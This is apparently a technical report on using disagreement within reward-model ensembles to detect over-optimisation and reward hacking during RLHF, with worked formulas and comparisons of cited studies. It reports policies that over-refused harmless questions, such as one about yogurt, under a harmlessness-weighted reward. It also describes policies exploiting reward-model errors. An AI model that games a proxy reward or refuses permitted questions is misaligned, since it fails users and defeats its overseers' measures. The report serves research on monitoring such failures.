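# Disagreement within a reward-model ensemble as a signal of uncertainty during policy training

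## Reward models, policy training and over-optimisation

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number meant to measure the answer's quality. Developers use reward models to train language models on tasks where nobody can write a formula for quality, such as summarising an article or giving advice. A reward-model ensemble is a set of several reward models, called members, that are built for the same task and score the same answers. Developers have some reason to trust the members' scores when they are close together, and reason to doubt them when they are spread out. Once the members exist, measuring the variance of their scores for one answer, called intra-ensemble variance, requires no new human labels. A developer can therefore track it throughout a training run, though it is harder to know how much to conclude from it.

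This report concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) divide into three stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, the developer fine-tunes a pretrained language model on human-written answers. Next, people compare pairs of the model's answers, and the developer trains a reward model on their choices. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model, now called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores higher. The second stage uses comparisons because most people can pick the better of two answers far more easily than they can write an ideal one.

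### Training on pairs of answers

Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model replied only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the user preferred that answer. The reward model learns from records of this kind, which contain a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, but no score for either answer.

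To get from choices to marks, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It ties the probability of a choice to the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward model's score and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of three points gives 0.95. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). If the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer one point below the Zuma answer, the loss on that pair is 1.31. If it scores the Ramaphosa answer one point above, the loss is 0.31. The network is usually a pretrained language model with a single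 scoring output in place of the layer that predicts words.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding ten points to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the scores. Two reward models can therefore agree on every preference while their scores differ by a constant across all answers to a prompt. This constant, called a prompt offset, does not affect how one reward model ranks answers to the same prompt, but it matters when comparing raw scores from several models.

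### Two ways to raise the score

Best-of-n sampling selects answers without changing the policy's weights. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, uses the reward model's scores to update the weights. Over thousands of small updates, it makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract the penalty β log(π(answer)/π₀(answer)) from the score, where π and π₀ are the probabilities of the answer under the current and the original policy. This reduces the reward for an answer that has become much more likely than it was at the start, and a larger β reduces it more.

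The KL divergence is the average of that log ratio over answers that the current policy generates. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. For best-of-n, researchers commonly calculate it from n alone, as log n − (n−1)/n, which gives about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Each additional nat requires nearly three times as many samples. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, stopped at n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats, where generating and scoring the answers to 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU-hours.

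Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula gives an upper bound on the divergence, not its exact value. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one of which has the higher reward. However many samples the developer draws, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit. The formula is close to accurate when the same answer is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples, which is a reasonable assumption for long free-form answers but not for yes-or-no questions.

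### The rise and fall of the gold reward

A higher score from a reward model does not necessarily mean a better answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures how the score and the quality of the answer diverge. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so the experiment used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. This model's score, called the gold reward, counts as the truth within the experiment. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. The team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. The score from a smaller model is called the proxy reward. The team then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n and by PPO, and recorded the gold reward along the way.

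The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first, peaked and then fell. Over-optimisation is the stage after the gold reward's peak.

Gao and colleagues fitted simple curves to the gold reward. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain over the original policy was about d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for PPO, with α and β fitted to each set-up. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that value. On this curve, a policy whose gold reward peaked at 2 nats would be no better than the original at 8 nats. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Gold reward fell less with larger proxies and more comparisons. Policy size had little effect on where the peak occurred, though the team tried only two sizes.

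KL divergence is a good measure of how much a policy has been optimised within one method, but a poor one for comparing methods. PPO reached a far higher KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain in reward, partly because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If the proxy were just the gold reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting for a high proxy reward would select partly for lucky noise, so the gold reward would lag behind the proxy but still rise. But if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may score length highly well past the point where length helps. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) explain in *Reward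 Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that policy training almost inevitably leads towards answers unlike the training data, because the comparisons come from the policy as it was before training. They collected fresh comparisons from the updated policy and retrained the reward model on them, repeating this for four rounds. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but a little remained after the fourth under every variant they tried.

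*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design of 2022, which had used small models, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. The aim was to find how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. The highest gold reward that best-of-n reached grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. That curve fits the smallest proxy barely better than log M does (R² of 0.992 against 0.990), so the exact form is less certain than the broad finding that returns to data diminish very fast. The paper's theory also implies that the safe KL divergence should grow like log M, so ten times as many comparisons would allow only about 2.3 more nats. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates reinforcement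 learning, so the law has not yet been tested on a policy in training.

In all this work the gold reward is itself a stand-in. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) applies the gold design to model judges that write out their reasoning before they score. Its gold judge agreed with readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs of stories, but the paper notes that this figure covers the original stories and not the ones a policy writes after optimisation, where a judge is most likely to go wrong.

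### Training without a gold reward

Some developers avoid the problem by not using a learned reward. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from January 2025, was trained on rule-based rewards for correct answers and correct format. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the model's developers had found that a neural reward model may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale training. Reward hacking is the broader term for scoring well without doing the task well. Rule-based rewards are enough where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding.

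Elsewhere, learned rewards remain in use, increasingly in the form of generative reward models, which are language models that write out a judgement before giving a score. NVIDIA trained one for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), citing evidence that generative reward models generalise better than Bradley-Terry ones and so lower the risk of reward hacking. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses one to compare every pair of the policy's answers to a prompt. Where a reference answer is available, the generative reward model in *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) gives a reward of 1 if the policy's answer is at least as good and 0 if it is worse. In *Autorubric* (2026), the reward comes from a judge that works through a list of expert-written criteria, about seven per prompt in the training example.

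These tasks have no gold reward. A developer who had a more accurate scorer and could afford to use it would train on it. The closest substitute is new human judgements, but a reliable estimate takes many labels, especially when the differences are small, and each further point on the curve needs a new set. The developer can track the proxy reward without collecting new labels, but it rises both before and after true quality peaks. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the usual pattern, in which the training reward keeps climbing and the run looks healthy while scores on downstream evaluations peak and then decline. Such evaluations help, but only for the abilities they cover.

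In Gao and colleagues' runs, the KL penalty worked like early stopping, with no measurable gain in gold reward at a given divergence. Early stopping is useful only to a developer who knows roughly where gold reward peaks, which depends on the reward model's size and data. A developer can set the penalty high to be safe, but this can hurt performance. When Coste and colleagues trained against a single reward model with noisy labels, a penalty weight of 0.2 removed over-optimisation but significantly reduced performance. These limitations explain the interest in a signal that needs no gold reward and responds to the answers the policy is currently writing.

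### Ensembles and two kinds of uncertainty

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that an ordinary single reward model, trained with the Bradley-Terry formula, gives no indication of how uncertain its scores are. A score of 2.3 looks the same whether the training data contained thousands of similar comparisons or none.

An ensemble allows one reward model's score to be compared with the scores of others. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical data with identical settings and changed only the random seed, which determines the starting weights of the scoring output and the order of the training examples. Many different scoring functions fit the same set of comparisons about equally well. Where the comparisons are dense, all five members learn to score answers similarly, but elsewhere their scores depend on the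 seed. Suppose every answer in the training pairs has between 50 and 300 words, and annotators tend to prefer the longer one. The members will all score a 250-word answer above a 100-word one. Beyond the training range, at 2,000 words, one member's scores may keep rising with length while another's level off and a third's fall. However, members that share their data and architecture can also extrapolate in the same wrong direction and so agree on a wrong score.

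Researchers disagree on whether reward-model ensembles require too much computation. Coste and colleagues say an ensemble requires relatively little compared with pretraining a larger model, because its members are all fine-tuned from one pretrained model. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calls the overhead prohibitive for large models in online training, where every member has to score every answer.

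The doubt about the 2,000-word answer is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data. Comparisons between very long answers would reduce it. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating this uncertainty in reward models, describes ensembles as the predominant approach. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or real disagreement in the labels, and more labels of the same kind do not remove it. Coste and colleagues report that human annotators typically agree on only 60 to 75% of pairs, and they simulated this in some experiments by flipping a quarter of the labels. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) estimates epistemic uncertainty from disagreement within an ensemble and aleatoric uncertainty from variability between annotators.

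The Bradley-Terry formula shows why disagreement between ensemble members can't stand in for disagreement between people. Suppose that 60% of people prefer a brief answer to a chatty one. With few training labels, the members may differ in which answer they score higher. With very many, they should all score the brief answer about 0.4 points higher, because σ(0.4) is roughly 0.6. The variance between the members would then be close to zero, even though 40% of people would still prefer the chatty answer.

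## How disagreement among reward models is measured

The usual measure of disagreement is intra-ensemble variance. If k members give an answer the scores r₁ to r_k, and r̄ is the average, then

variance = [(r₁ − r̄)² + … + (r_k − r̄)²] / k

The standard deviation is the square root of this variance and has the same units as the scores. Coste and colleagues divide by k, as here. *RewardUQ* divides by k − 1, the usual correction for calculating the mean r̄ from the same scores, which makes the variance of five scores 25% larger.

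Suppose that five members score two answers to the same prompt:

| Answer | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| B | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.776 |

The members nearly agree on A. On B, four scores lie between 0.5 and 1.2, and the first member gives 3.0. Variance squares each deviation, so the 3.0 produces about three quarters of B's variance. This sensitivity to outliers is useful here because B has the higher average, and a policy trained on the average would move towards B even though three of the five members prefer A.

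### Preference probabilities and rankings

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) measured disagreement about the choice between two answers, to find which pairs of summaries were most worth sending to human labellers. In the example, B's score minus A's is 2.0, −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.3 for the five members. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these differences give probabilities of 0.88, 0.45, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.43 that people prefer B. The variance of these probabilities is 0.028.

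With probabilities, unlike raw scores, the total uncertainty about a label splits exactly into two parts. The average probability is 0.55, so a yes-or-no label has a variance of 0.247. Of this, 0.028 is disagreement between members and represents epistemic uncertainty. The other 0.219 is the average uncertainty within each member's own prediction and represents aleatoric uncertainty.

The sigmoid flattens out at large score differences, so this measure barely changes when members disagree about how much better an answer is. If one member puts B five points ahead and another puts it eight points ahead, their probabilities are 0.993 and 0.9997. This is a drawback in policy training, which keeps pushing scores higher long after the preference is settled.

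Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared the reward models' rankings instead of their scores. They sampled five answers per prompt at intervals during training, had pairs of reward models rank them, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. This is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. With n answers it equals 1 − 6D/(n(n² − 1)), where D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Swapping two neighbours among five answers lowers it from 1 to 0.9, whether their scores are 0.01 or three points apart. So if the policy's answers are all about equally good, the correlation can be low even though the models give each answer nearly the same score. The correlation also needs several answers to each prompt. The variance of the models' scores can be calculated for each answer separately, so it can be used in the training objective.

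### Prompt offsets and scale

If a prompt offset of 2 is added to the first member's scores, it gives A 3.0 and B 5.0. It still scores B 2.0 higher than A, so no preference has changed, but A's variance rises from 0.02 to 0.66 and B's from 0.776 to 2.776. Dividing one variance by the other doesn't remove the offset's effect, because B's variance is about 39 times A's before the offset and about four times A's after it.

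Raw scores can therefore exaggerate disagreement. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models' scores for one correct answer about who created Superman varied widely. They attribute the variation to limited data and the randomness of training, and they may well be right. But some of it could come from prompt offsets, and scores for a single answer can't show how much.

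Offsets also affect some ways of combining the members' scores. An offset in one member doesn't change how the average ranks the answers to a prompt, since it moves every answer's average by the same amount, but it can change how the minimum ranks them. In the original example, the lowest score is 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B, so A wins. Subtracting 2 from both of the first member's scores changes the lowest to −1.0 for A and leaves it at 0.5 for B, so B wins, again with no change in any member's preference.

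To pull every member towards the same zero point, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty during reward training, equal to 0.01 times the square of the sum of the two scores in each training pair. Scores of 5 and 3 have the same Bradley-Terry loss as scores of 1 and −1, but the first pair incurs a penalty of 0.64 and the second incurs none. The penalty applies only to the training prompts, so its effect has to carry over to new ones. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and calls it crucial but often overlooked. Even so, its search for the best settings chose a penalty weight of zero for the small scoring heads on three of the ten base models.

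The developer can also centre the scores after training, by subtracting from each member's score that member's average over several answers to the same prompt. This removes the offset exactly, but if A and B are the only answers used, both end up with a variance of 0.185, because centring divides the disagreement about B equally between them. Centring on the policy's current answers can remove real disagreement. If the policy has come to write 2,000 words in reply to everything, and the members score that length differently, each member's error is nearly constant across those answers, so centring removes it along with the offset. Using a fixed set of answers from the original policy avoids this.

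Ensemble members can also score answers on different scales, which makes their disagreement harder to measure. Doubling all of a model's scores changes the Bradley-Terry loss, but the training comparisons constrain scale only loosely. Once a model ranks almost every training pair correctly, stretching its scores lowers the loss further, so the final scale depends on the length of training and the regularisation. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found different scales in different reward models and had to rescale the scores before comparing calibration. A simple method is to divide each member's scores by their standard deviation over a fixed set of answers. Also subtracting each member's overall average does not remove prompt offsets, because they differ from prompt to prompt.

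Raw variances from two ensembles are not comparable, because doubling every score quadruples the variance without changing any ranking. A variance of 0.5 in one ensemble may therefore reflect less disagreement than 0.1 in another. It is better to compare how much each variance has grown relative to its starting value, provided that the developer has first dealt with constant offsets between the models' scores.

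### The error from having few members

Five scores give a poor estimate of a variance. If the members' scores are normally distributed, the estimate's relative standard error is √(2/(k − 1)) for k members, which is 0.71 for five, 0.47 for ten and 0.32 for twenty. Reducing it to 0.10 would take 201 members. With five members, 10% of estimates fall outside the range from 0.18 to 2.4 times the true variance, and two independent estimates of the same variance differ by a factor of three or more about 31% of the time. The variance measured on a single answer is therefore weak evidence unless it is very large.

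Coste and colleagues measured the gold reward of the final policy and found that five ensemble members gave little benefit over four. Four or five members may be enough to improve the training signal but still too few to measure disagreement precisely.

Developers usually average the variance over many prompts, but this reduces the error less than it would if a reward model's errors on different answers were independent. Banerjee and colleagues assume such independence in their theory, and under that assumption averaging over 1,000 answers would cut the relative error of the variance estimate from 0.71 to about 0.02. But the same five members score all 1,000 answers, so if one of them overvalues length, its scores will differ from the others' on every long answer. The average then reflects the disagreement among these five members, which may be well above or below what another five would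 show. In the extreme case, where each member's error is a single number multiplied by the answer's length, the relative error stays at 0.71 however many prompts are averaged.

An error bar calculated from prompts alone is too narrow because it omits the variation that comes from which members are in the ensemble. A developer can roughly estimate that variation by leaving out each member in turn and recalculating, or estimate it better by training a second ensemble. Comparisons of the same ensemble at two points in a run are less affected, as long as the same members differ from the rest at both points. Held-out data won't necessarily identify an unusual member. In one set of five reward models that Coste and colleagues trained, the one with the highest validation loss did not over-optimise under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did.

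### Ways of building the members

An ensemble can only show disagreement if its members differ, and the cheap ways of building one tend to produce members that are alike.

| What differs between members | What the developer trains for each | What it takes to score an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-training seed | A full copy of the reward model | A pass through every copy |
| Pretraining seed as well | A new pretrained model, then a reward model | A pass through every copy |
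| Bootstrapped data as well as the reward-training seed | A full copy of the reward model | A pass through every copy |
| Low-rank adapter | A small addition to a shared model | A pass for every adapter, with one base model in memory |
| Small head on a frozen model | A small scoring network | One pass through the base model, then the heads |

Bootstrapping means giving each member a different random sample of the comparisons. Gleave and Irving gave each comparison a weight of 2 or 0 at random for each member and kept those weights throughout training, so every member learned from about half of the data. They checked whether members disagreed more where the ensemble was more wrong, using labels from a known source. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was never above 0.36. It tended to be higher with bootstrapping, but the difference was not significant. Coste and colleagues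 chose not to divide the data, because a member trained on less of it has a higher validation loss.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the members of their ensemble were too similar because all had started from one pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues tested the effect of shared pretraining. They pretrained five versions of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. They trained five reward models from each version. The largest reward models, with 3 billion parameters, were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons of summaries, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, but they differed much more when choosing the best of 64 new summaries. Pairs that shared a pretrained model chose the same summary 43% of the time, compared with 26% for pairs that didn't. For the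 smallest models, with 220 million parameters, the figures were 59% and 30%.

A pretrain ensemble is clearly more diverse than a fine-tune ensemble, but it requires five pretraining runs, which few developers of large models could justify for this purpose alone. The released checkpoints are small models by current standards.

Training each ensemble member as a low-rank adapter (LoRA) takes far fewer computing resources than fine-tuning each one in full. The developer freezes the pretrained weights, adds a matrix product BA to each chosen weight matrix, and trains only A and B. For a d × d weight matrix, A is r × d and B is d × r, with r far smaller than d. B starts at zero, so all members begin with the same network beneath the scoring layer, whatever their seeds. Zhai and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble of such adapters estimated uncertainty badly, and they attributed this to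 a lack of diversity.

Their remedy is to reward differences between the adapters. They stack the A matrices of all N members into one matrix with N × r rows. Its rank is at most r if the members are identical and N × r if all the rows are linearly independent. Rank is hard to optimise directly, so they maximise the ratio of the matrix's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) to its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Dividing by the Frobenius norm stops training from raising the measure just by enlarging the weights. In the simplest case, where each adapter's rows are perpendicular and equally long, the ratio is √5 times as high for five completely distinct adapters as for five identical ones.

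The whole ensemble trained only 1.25% as many parameters as Llama 2 7B contains, though calculating the singular values took extra time. On that model, the diversity term raised accuracy from 71.0% to 72.0% and slightly improved calibration. On a model with about 330 million parameters, it made no real difference to either. The training formula applies the preference loss to the average of the members' scores, so a member can rank a pair wrongly without penalty if the others make up for it. The spread between such members is therefore not quite the same as the spread between models that each fit the data.

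Small heads on a frozen model take the least compute of the options, because the large network runs only once per answer. They are also the most constrained, because each head's only input is the list of numbers the frozen model uses to represent the answer. If two answers have the same representation, each head must give them the same score, however much the heads differ from one another.

### The RewardUQ comparison

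Most papers adopt one of these methods without testing the others. *RewardUQ* compares four. Two are ensembles, one made of 20 small heads on a frozen model and the other of eight low-rank adapters. The third uses a single policy trained on preferences, whose probabilities imply a reward, and gets 20 scores by switching off random parts of its final layer 20 times. The fourth is a Bayesian linear head, a single scoring layer with a probability distribution over its weights. Its uncertainty is large for answers with features that rarely differed between the two answers in a training pair.

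The base models came from two families. The Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, are general language models. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion, are Qwen3 models already trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. The team trained each method on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and tested it on RewardBench, a standard benchmark of answer pairs.

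Every method had to supply a score and an uncertainty, which together gave an interval. For the small heads, the interval was the average plus or minus two standard deviations. A prediction counted as confident if the intervals for the two answers did not overlap. In the five-member example, A's interval runs from 0.68 to 1.32 and B's from −0.67 to 3.27, so the preference for B is not confident. The test computes each answer's interval separately, so a prompt offset in one member widens both intervals and can make a unanimous preference count as not confident.

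The ranking score adds credit for confident correct predictions and subtracts it for confident wrong ones:

score = CT/(T + 0.2F) − CF/(F + 0.2T)

T and F are the numbers of correct and wrong predictions, CT is the number of confident correct predictions, and CF is the number of confident wrong ones. For example, if a method gets 80 of 100 pairs right, and 40 of its correct predictions and four of its wrong ones are confident, it scores 0.48 − 0.11 = 0.37.

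The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings but fell behind the small heads on one dataset. The base model's size and prior training mattered most. The two methods that rely on a frozen model did far better on Skywork models than on general ones, where the adapters and the dropout method outperformed them. Larger models scored higher, but the gains shrank as size increased, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. The small heads' intervals became noticeably less reliable with the largest general model, which has 32 billion parameters.

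The paper concludes that much earlier work, which mostly started from general models, could have done better with a different starting point. That seems right, though 26 million extra preference pairs would probably improve almost any reward model. Ensemble members that share a starting point may also share errors. RewardBench contains fixed pairs of answers, and the study deliberately left out policy training, so the paper's ranking may not hold for answers that a policy has optimised against the reward model.

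### Variance from a single model, and variance across answers

Some methods estimate uncertainty without an ensemble. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained one network, called PURM, to output an average score μ and a spread s for each answer. The predicted probability that people prefer answer 1 over answer 2 is the average of the sigmoid over a normal distribution with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance s₁² + s₂². A smaller spread makes the recorded choice more probable when the network ranks a training pair correctly, while a larger spread does so when it ranks the pair wrongly. The network should therefore learn to give a wide spread to the answers it tends to get wrong.

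That argument requires averaging the sigmoid first and then taking the logarithm. The code printed in the paper instead takes the logarithm of each sample's sigmoid and then averages. Because the log-sigmoid is concave everywhere, this loss favours a smaller spread on every pair, including wrongly ranked pairs.

PURM does not use the spread directly as its measure of uncertainty, because a large spread means little if the average scores lie very far apart. Instead, it calculates how much an answer's distribution overlaps with those of many other answers. For two answers this overlap, called the Bhattacharyya coefficient, is

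√(2s₁s₂/(s₁² + s₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(4(s₁² + s₂²)))

The overlap between two answers' scores can rise because the spreads grow or because the averages move closer together. It is 0.88 when both spreads are 1 and the averages are one point apart, and practically zero when both spreads are 10 and the averages are 10,000 points apart.

When Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the training labels, PURM's uncertainty rose until about half were reversed, then fell. It was also 48 to 110% higher on mathematical, legal, Chinese and Japanese data than on ordinary chat. Both noisy labels and unfamiliar material can therefore raise PURM's uncertainty, and a developer can't tell from the number which is the cause. Ensemble variance, by contrast, is meant to measure only epistemic uncertainty. On RewardBench, an ensemble of five ordinary reward models was slightly more accurate than PURM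 in three of four categories, but required roughly five times the computation.

Banerjee and colleagues also asked a language model to give a range for each score, and to widen it where people would be likely to disagree. They treated every value in the range as equally likely, which gives a variance of (b − a)²/12 for a range from a to b. This variance is one model's estimate of how much people would disagree, so it could be large even if every reward model in an ensemble gave the same score.

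"Reward variance" often means the spread of one reward model's scores across different answers to the same prompt. In the table of scores above, this is the variance down a column, while ensemble variance is the variance along a row. The variance of the scores for A and B is 1.0 for the first member and 0.01 for the second. A prompt offset changes neither figure. High reward variance is often useful because the policy learns from differences between its answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that this variance, measured before training, strongly predicted how fast both the proxy reward and the true reward rose. The policy improved more slowly with a perfectly accurate reward model that gave all answers similar scores than with less accurate ones.

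Some training methods compare a group of answers to one prompt and standardise their scores. The variance within the group includes both real differences in quality and noise from the reward model. An answer that the model scores unreliably may get an extreme score by chance and so have a large influence on the update. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* separates the two sources of variance and gives less weight to the answers whose scores are least certain. It estimates the noise from the width of an interval that a single reward model predicts.

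## Why disagreement rises as the policy is optimised

Disagreement within the ensemble should rise during policy training for two reasons. First, the policy moves towards answers unlike those in the training comparisons. Ensemble members agree least on these answers because the comparisons don't determine how to score them, so the members extrapolate differently. Second, training favours answers that some member overrates, and the other members tend to score those answers lower. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) suggests tracking this disagreement as one way to notice over-optimisation.

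### Distance from the training comparisons

The simplest reward model in Liu and colleagues' statistical survey scores an answer with a weighted sum of features, the numbers the network uses to represent the answer. LLaMA 7B has 4,096 of these features. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences in score, so a comparison gives information about a feature's weight only if the two answers differ in that feature. If the training pairs hardly differ in some features, many weights for those features fit the data about equally well. Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification.

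Suppose the answers in the training pairs differ a lot in accuracy but never by more than 50 words in length. The members will settle on similar weights for accuracy. Their weights for length might have a standard deviation of 0.1 points per 100 words, or 0.05 points across a 50-word difference. If the policy's answers then grow by 2,000 words, the standard deviation becomes 2 points, and the variance is 1,600 times as high as it was for 50 words. Disagreement rises even though the members haven't changed, because the policy has moved in a direction that the comparisons barely covered.

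The models in an ensemble already disagree somewhat before policy training begins, and training adds to that disagreement. Banerjee and colleagues compared ten identically trained models on the difference in score between accepted and rejected answers, which removes prompt offsets, and the models still differed.

As the policy moves away from the original, the reward models also make errors that don't show up as disagreement. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers a reward model that is too simple to represent people's preferences exactly. Its best fit depends on which answers the comparisons contain, so a model fitted to the original policy's answers is wrong for later ones, even with unlimited data. If that best fit is unique, unlimited data would also lead every ensemble member to the same wrong scores, with zero variance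 between them.

### Selection of overrated answers

Optimisation moves a policy towards outputs that the training reward model scores highly. These can include mistakes that another reward model may score lower. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports an example from training on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness. When harmlessness counted for most of the reward, policies refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training mistakenly gave these refusals positive scores, which reinforced them, while a held-out reward model gave them negative scores.

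Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how strong this effect can be in best-of-n sampling. They write each score as the answer's quality, plus an offset for the prompt, plus an error that varies from answer to answer. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the expected error of the chosen answer is at most

√(2v log n)

where v is the variance of the error (or a slightly larger constant for some distributions). Choosing among 64 answers can therefore produce an average error of up to 2.9 standard deviations, even though the average error across all 64 is zero. The bound grows slowly: squaring the number of answers raises it by only 41%.

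Another test of selection used grade-school mathematics problems, with 32 answers per problem. The best single judge overstated the quality of its chosen answer by 0.104 more, on a calibrated scale, than the average of five judges did. The accuracy of the chosen answers was not clearly different. The generator solved only about 3% of the problems, so the test provides little evidence about stronger policies. Still, the greater overstatement by the single judge is what we would expect from selection, because averaging cancels part of the errors that affect a single judge's choices in full.

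### The covariance rule

Distance and selection both fit into one formula. It applies to an idealised policy, the one that maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use the known solution to this problem:

π_η(y) = π₀(y) e^(ηr(y)) / Z(η), where η = 1/β

Here π₀(y) is the starting policy's probability of answer y, r(y) is the reward being optimised, and Z(η) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting η to 0 gives the starting policy. As η grows, the policy gives more probability to high-reward answers. If one answer's reward is one point higher than another's, its odds against the other are e^η times what they were under the starting policy.

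Let V(y) be the variance of the members' scores for answer y. The members stay fixed during policy training, so V(y) never changes for a given answer, and the expected variance changes only because the probabilities do. Taking the logarithm of the formula and differentiating gives

d log π_η(y)/dη = r(y) − E_η[r]

where E_η means the average over the current policy's answers. An answer gains probability whenever its reward is above the current average. Multiplying both sides by V(y)π_η(y) and adding up over all answers gives the rule:

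dE_η[V]/dη = E_η[V × r] − E_η[V] × E_η[r] = Cov_η(V, r)

The expected variance rises only while higher-reward answers are also higher-variance answers, among the answers that the policy currently writes.

Answers A and B from the earlier table have average scores of 1.0 and 1.3 and variances of 0.02 and 0.776. If the starting policy writes each half the time, the expected variance is 0.398. Training on the average score makes B more likely, and at η = 5 the policy writes B 82% of the time, with an expected variance of 0.638. The rise slows as A disappears, and the expected variance cannot exceed 0.776. Training only on the second member's score, which is higher for A, would lower the expected variance towards 0.02. With the same ensemble and answers, disagreement can therefore rise or fall depending on which reward the policy is trained on.

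B's average and variance are both high because one member scored it 3.0, but this pattern need not be typical. Suppose that the k members' errors are independent of each other and of quality, and have the same distribution for every answer. The covariance between the average score and the variance is then (k − 1)μ₃/k², where μ₃ is the third central moment of the errors, a measure of how lopsided they are. The covariance is zero for symmetric errors, because a score that is far too low adds as much variance as one that is far too high, but lowers the average. If the errors are normal, training on the average never raises the variance merely by selecting answers with high averages.

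Training the policy on a single member raises disagreement even when errors are normally distributed. In an ensemble of five, raising that member's average error by two standard deviations increases the expected variance by 80%, because the other four members' average errors stay the same. Selection should therefore affect disagreement most when one reward model provides the training reward and the others are used only for monitoring.

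The rule also describes how fast the variance rises at first. For small η, the KL divergence is about η²Var(r)/2, so the change in expected variance is about

ρ × SD(V) × √(2KL)

where ρ is the correlation between V and r across the starting policy's answers. If high-reward answers are already the more disputed ones, the variance rises steeply from the first step. If ρ is zero, any rise starts more slowly, in proportion to the KL divergence itself.

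For a larger change, there is an exact formula that uses only the starting policy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved it for the gain in any second score when a policy is optimised for r, and V can take the place of that second score:

E_η[V] − E₀[V] = Cov₀(V, e^(ηr)/E₀[e^(ηr)])

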